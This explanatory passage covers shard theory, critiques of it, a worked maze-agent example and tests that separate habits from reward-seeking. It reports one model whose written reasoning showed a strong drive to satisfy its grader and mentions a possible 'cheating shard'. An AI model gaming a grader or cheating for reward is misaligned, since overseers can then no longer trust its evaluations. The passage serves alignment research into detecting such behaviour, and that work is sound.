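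### Shard theory

The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed a more general account of context-dependent behaviour, called *shard theory*. A *shard* is a set of computations that helped obtain reward in the past and becomes active in similar contexts. For example, someone who has often enjoyed doughnuts might have a doughnut shard that influences their choices near a bakery but is inactive elsewhere. On this view, reward leaves an agent with many separate influences rather than the goal of getting reward, and these influences may conflict when several are active at once.

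Mini and colleagues' maze network, which they describe as pursuing multiple goals, seems to fit.

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* objects that the basic definition of a shard is not very informative about agents trained by policy gradient. Such training makes whatever came before reward more likely in similar situations, and calling the result a shard adds no new predictions. The definition also excludes useless actions that training strengthens, like the cat's turn to the left, because they never helped to obtain reward.

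The same essay identifies claims that could be wrong, including that shards are inactive most of the time and work largely independently, each adding to the log-probabilities of the actions it favours. Policy-gradient training doesn't require this structure. The same rewards could produce a network whose parts all depend on one another, or one that first identifies the kind of situation and then selects a single action for it.

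Suppose a maze agent reaches a junction where left leads to the cheese and right leads to the old corner. In mazes where only the cheese affects its choice, it goes left 88% of the time (log-odds of +2.0). In mazes where only the corner does, it goes left 23% of the time (−1.2). If the two influences are independent and additive, the log-odds with both present should be +0.8, so the agent should go left about 69% of the time at any such junction. If the network instead settles on one goal first, the agent should go left 88% of the time in mazes where it settles on the cheese and 23% of the time in mazes where it settles on the corner.

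Choices alone can't show whether shards are separate, since different networks can produce the same choices. Researchers would also have to find the part of the network that draws the agent towards the corner and switch it off. If shards are separate, the pull of the cheese should remain as strong as before. Brown and Young's results partly support the idea that influences add up, because adding values for colour and shape predicted most choices. But they tested only behaviour, and their method doesn't require the network to have separate parts.

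The written reasoning of Qi and colleagues' model showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. This looks like the goal of getting reward, which shard theory says training doesn't normally produce. A contributor to *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* (2026) argues that the theory describes current language models fairly well, but doesn't rule out that more intelligent ones will come to pursue reward itself. Either account could explain why Qi and colleagues' model behaved well without a grader. A cheating shard might be inactive in that setting, or a model that wants reward might have nothing to gain by cheating.

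Researchers can distinguish a habit left over from past rewards from the pursuit of reward by changing what a model believes about its reward. A habit should continue for a while, whereas a model that pursues reward should switch at once. In one such test, described on OpenAI's alignment blog, further training convinces a model that the grader prefers one style of Python code. If the model then adopts that style, it may be seeking reward, but it may also have concluded that users prefer the style, or the training may have brought the style to mind. OpenAI therefore makes the grader's supposed preference conflict with that of another authority, so that the model has to choose. If a model followed the grader's preference on something that had never earned it reward, habit would be a poor explanation.
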